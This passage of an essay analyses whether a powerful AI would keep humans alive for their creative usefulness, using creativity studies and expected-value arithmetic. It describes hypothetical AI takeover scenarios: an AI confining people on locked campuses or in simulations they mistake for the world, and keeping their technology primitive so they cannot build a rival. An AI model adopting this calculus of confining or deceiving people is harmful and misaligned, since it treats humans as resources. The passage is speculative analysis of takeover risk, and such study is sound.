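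A study of working scientists found a much larger difference. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute supports people for years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, whereas the grants are shorter and tied to particular projects. The institute's biologists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and explored more new topics. The biologists weren't randomly assigned to their funding, so the institute's skill at spotting talent may explain some of the difference.

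Other evidence suggests that people can still do creative work under a lot of control. In 2012, Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi pooled 60 studies and found that rewards tend to increase creativity when people know they are being rewarded for it. In the 1940s, Andrei Tupolev led the design of one of the Soviet Union's best bombers while imprisoned in a secret police design bureau. Musk made much the same point to Patel about physicists under the Nazis and the Soviets, saying that people who can't escape a system will do physics within it.

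Even if control reduces originality, the AI has to weigh that loss against the resources control saves. Suppose a free person produces ideas worth 100 units and uses resources worth 40, for a net gain of 60. If a confined person uses only 5 units, the AI gains more from confinement as long as the person's ideas are still worth more than 65, a loss of less than 35%. The psychological studies can't show whether the loss would be larger than that, since no ethical experiment could confine people for life to measure it.

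The studies also concern a narrow kind of freedom. The biologists could choose their own problems and methods, and an AI could allow that on a locked campus where nobody could leave, vote or have children without permission. If creativity depends on feeling independent, whether or not the independence is real, an AI could also raise people in a closed town or a simulation that they took for the whole world.

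People would be better protected if the AI valued their independence from it. Since relying on an AI can make people's ideas more like its own, an AI that wanted a separate point of view might leave whole societies to run themselves. This is probably the most freedom people could get by being useful. But an AI that left people alone wouldn't necessarily treat them well. If it wanted their ideas to stay independent, it would have a reason not to cure their diseases or stop their wars, since either would change how they lived and thought. It might also keep their technology primitive so that they couldn't build a rival.

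### Lives not worth living

This makes it risky to try to persuade an AI that people are useful. One reader of the 2023 open letter reported a disturbing feeling that arguments for preserving humanity that leave out its welfare might trade a risk of extinction for a risk of enormous suffering. The reader wasn't confident that the letter would raise or lower either risk.

The exchange can be a bad one even if good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Suppose the argument works, and an AI that would have killed everyone keeps them instead. Let g be the chance that it gives them good lives, G the value of that outcome, and B how bad it would be if it gave them terrible ones. If extinction counts as zero, persuading the AI was worthwhile only if

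g × G > (1 − g) × B.

If B and G are equal, g has to be more than half. If B is ten times G, perhaps because the AI would breed far more people than would choose to exist, g has to be above 91%. Someone who thinks that almost any life is better than none will put B much lower, and might accept the exchange even if g is quite low.

Yudkowsky and Soares would put g close to zero for an AI that kept people only for their usefulness. The evidence on creativity supports a somewhat higher value, at least for an AI that wanted original ideas and couldn't get them from confined people. It doesn't support a higher value for an AI that wanted brains as processors, and the hens are the closer comparison in that case. Writers of open letters could try to raise g by asking for good treatment and explaining what people need to live well, but that would work only on an AI that already cared a little about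 what people want.
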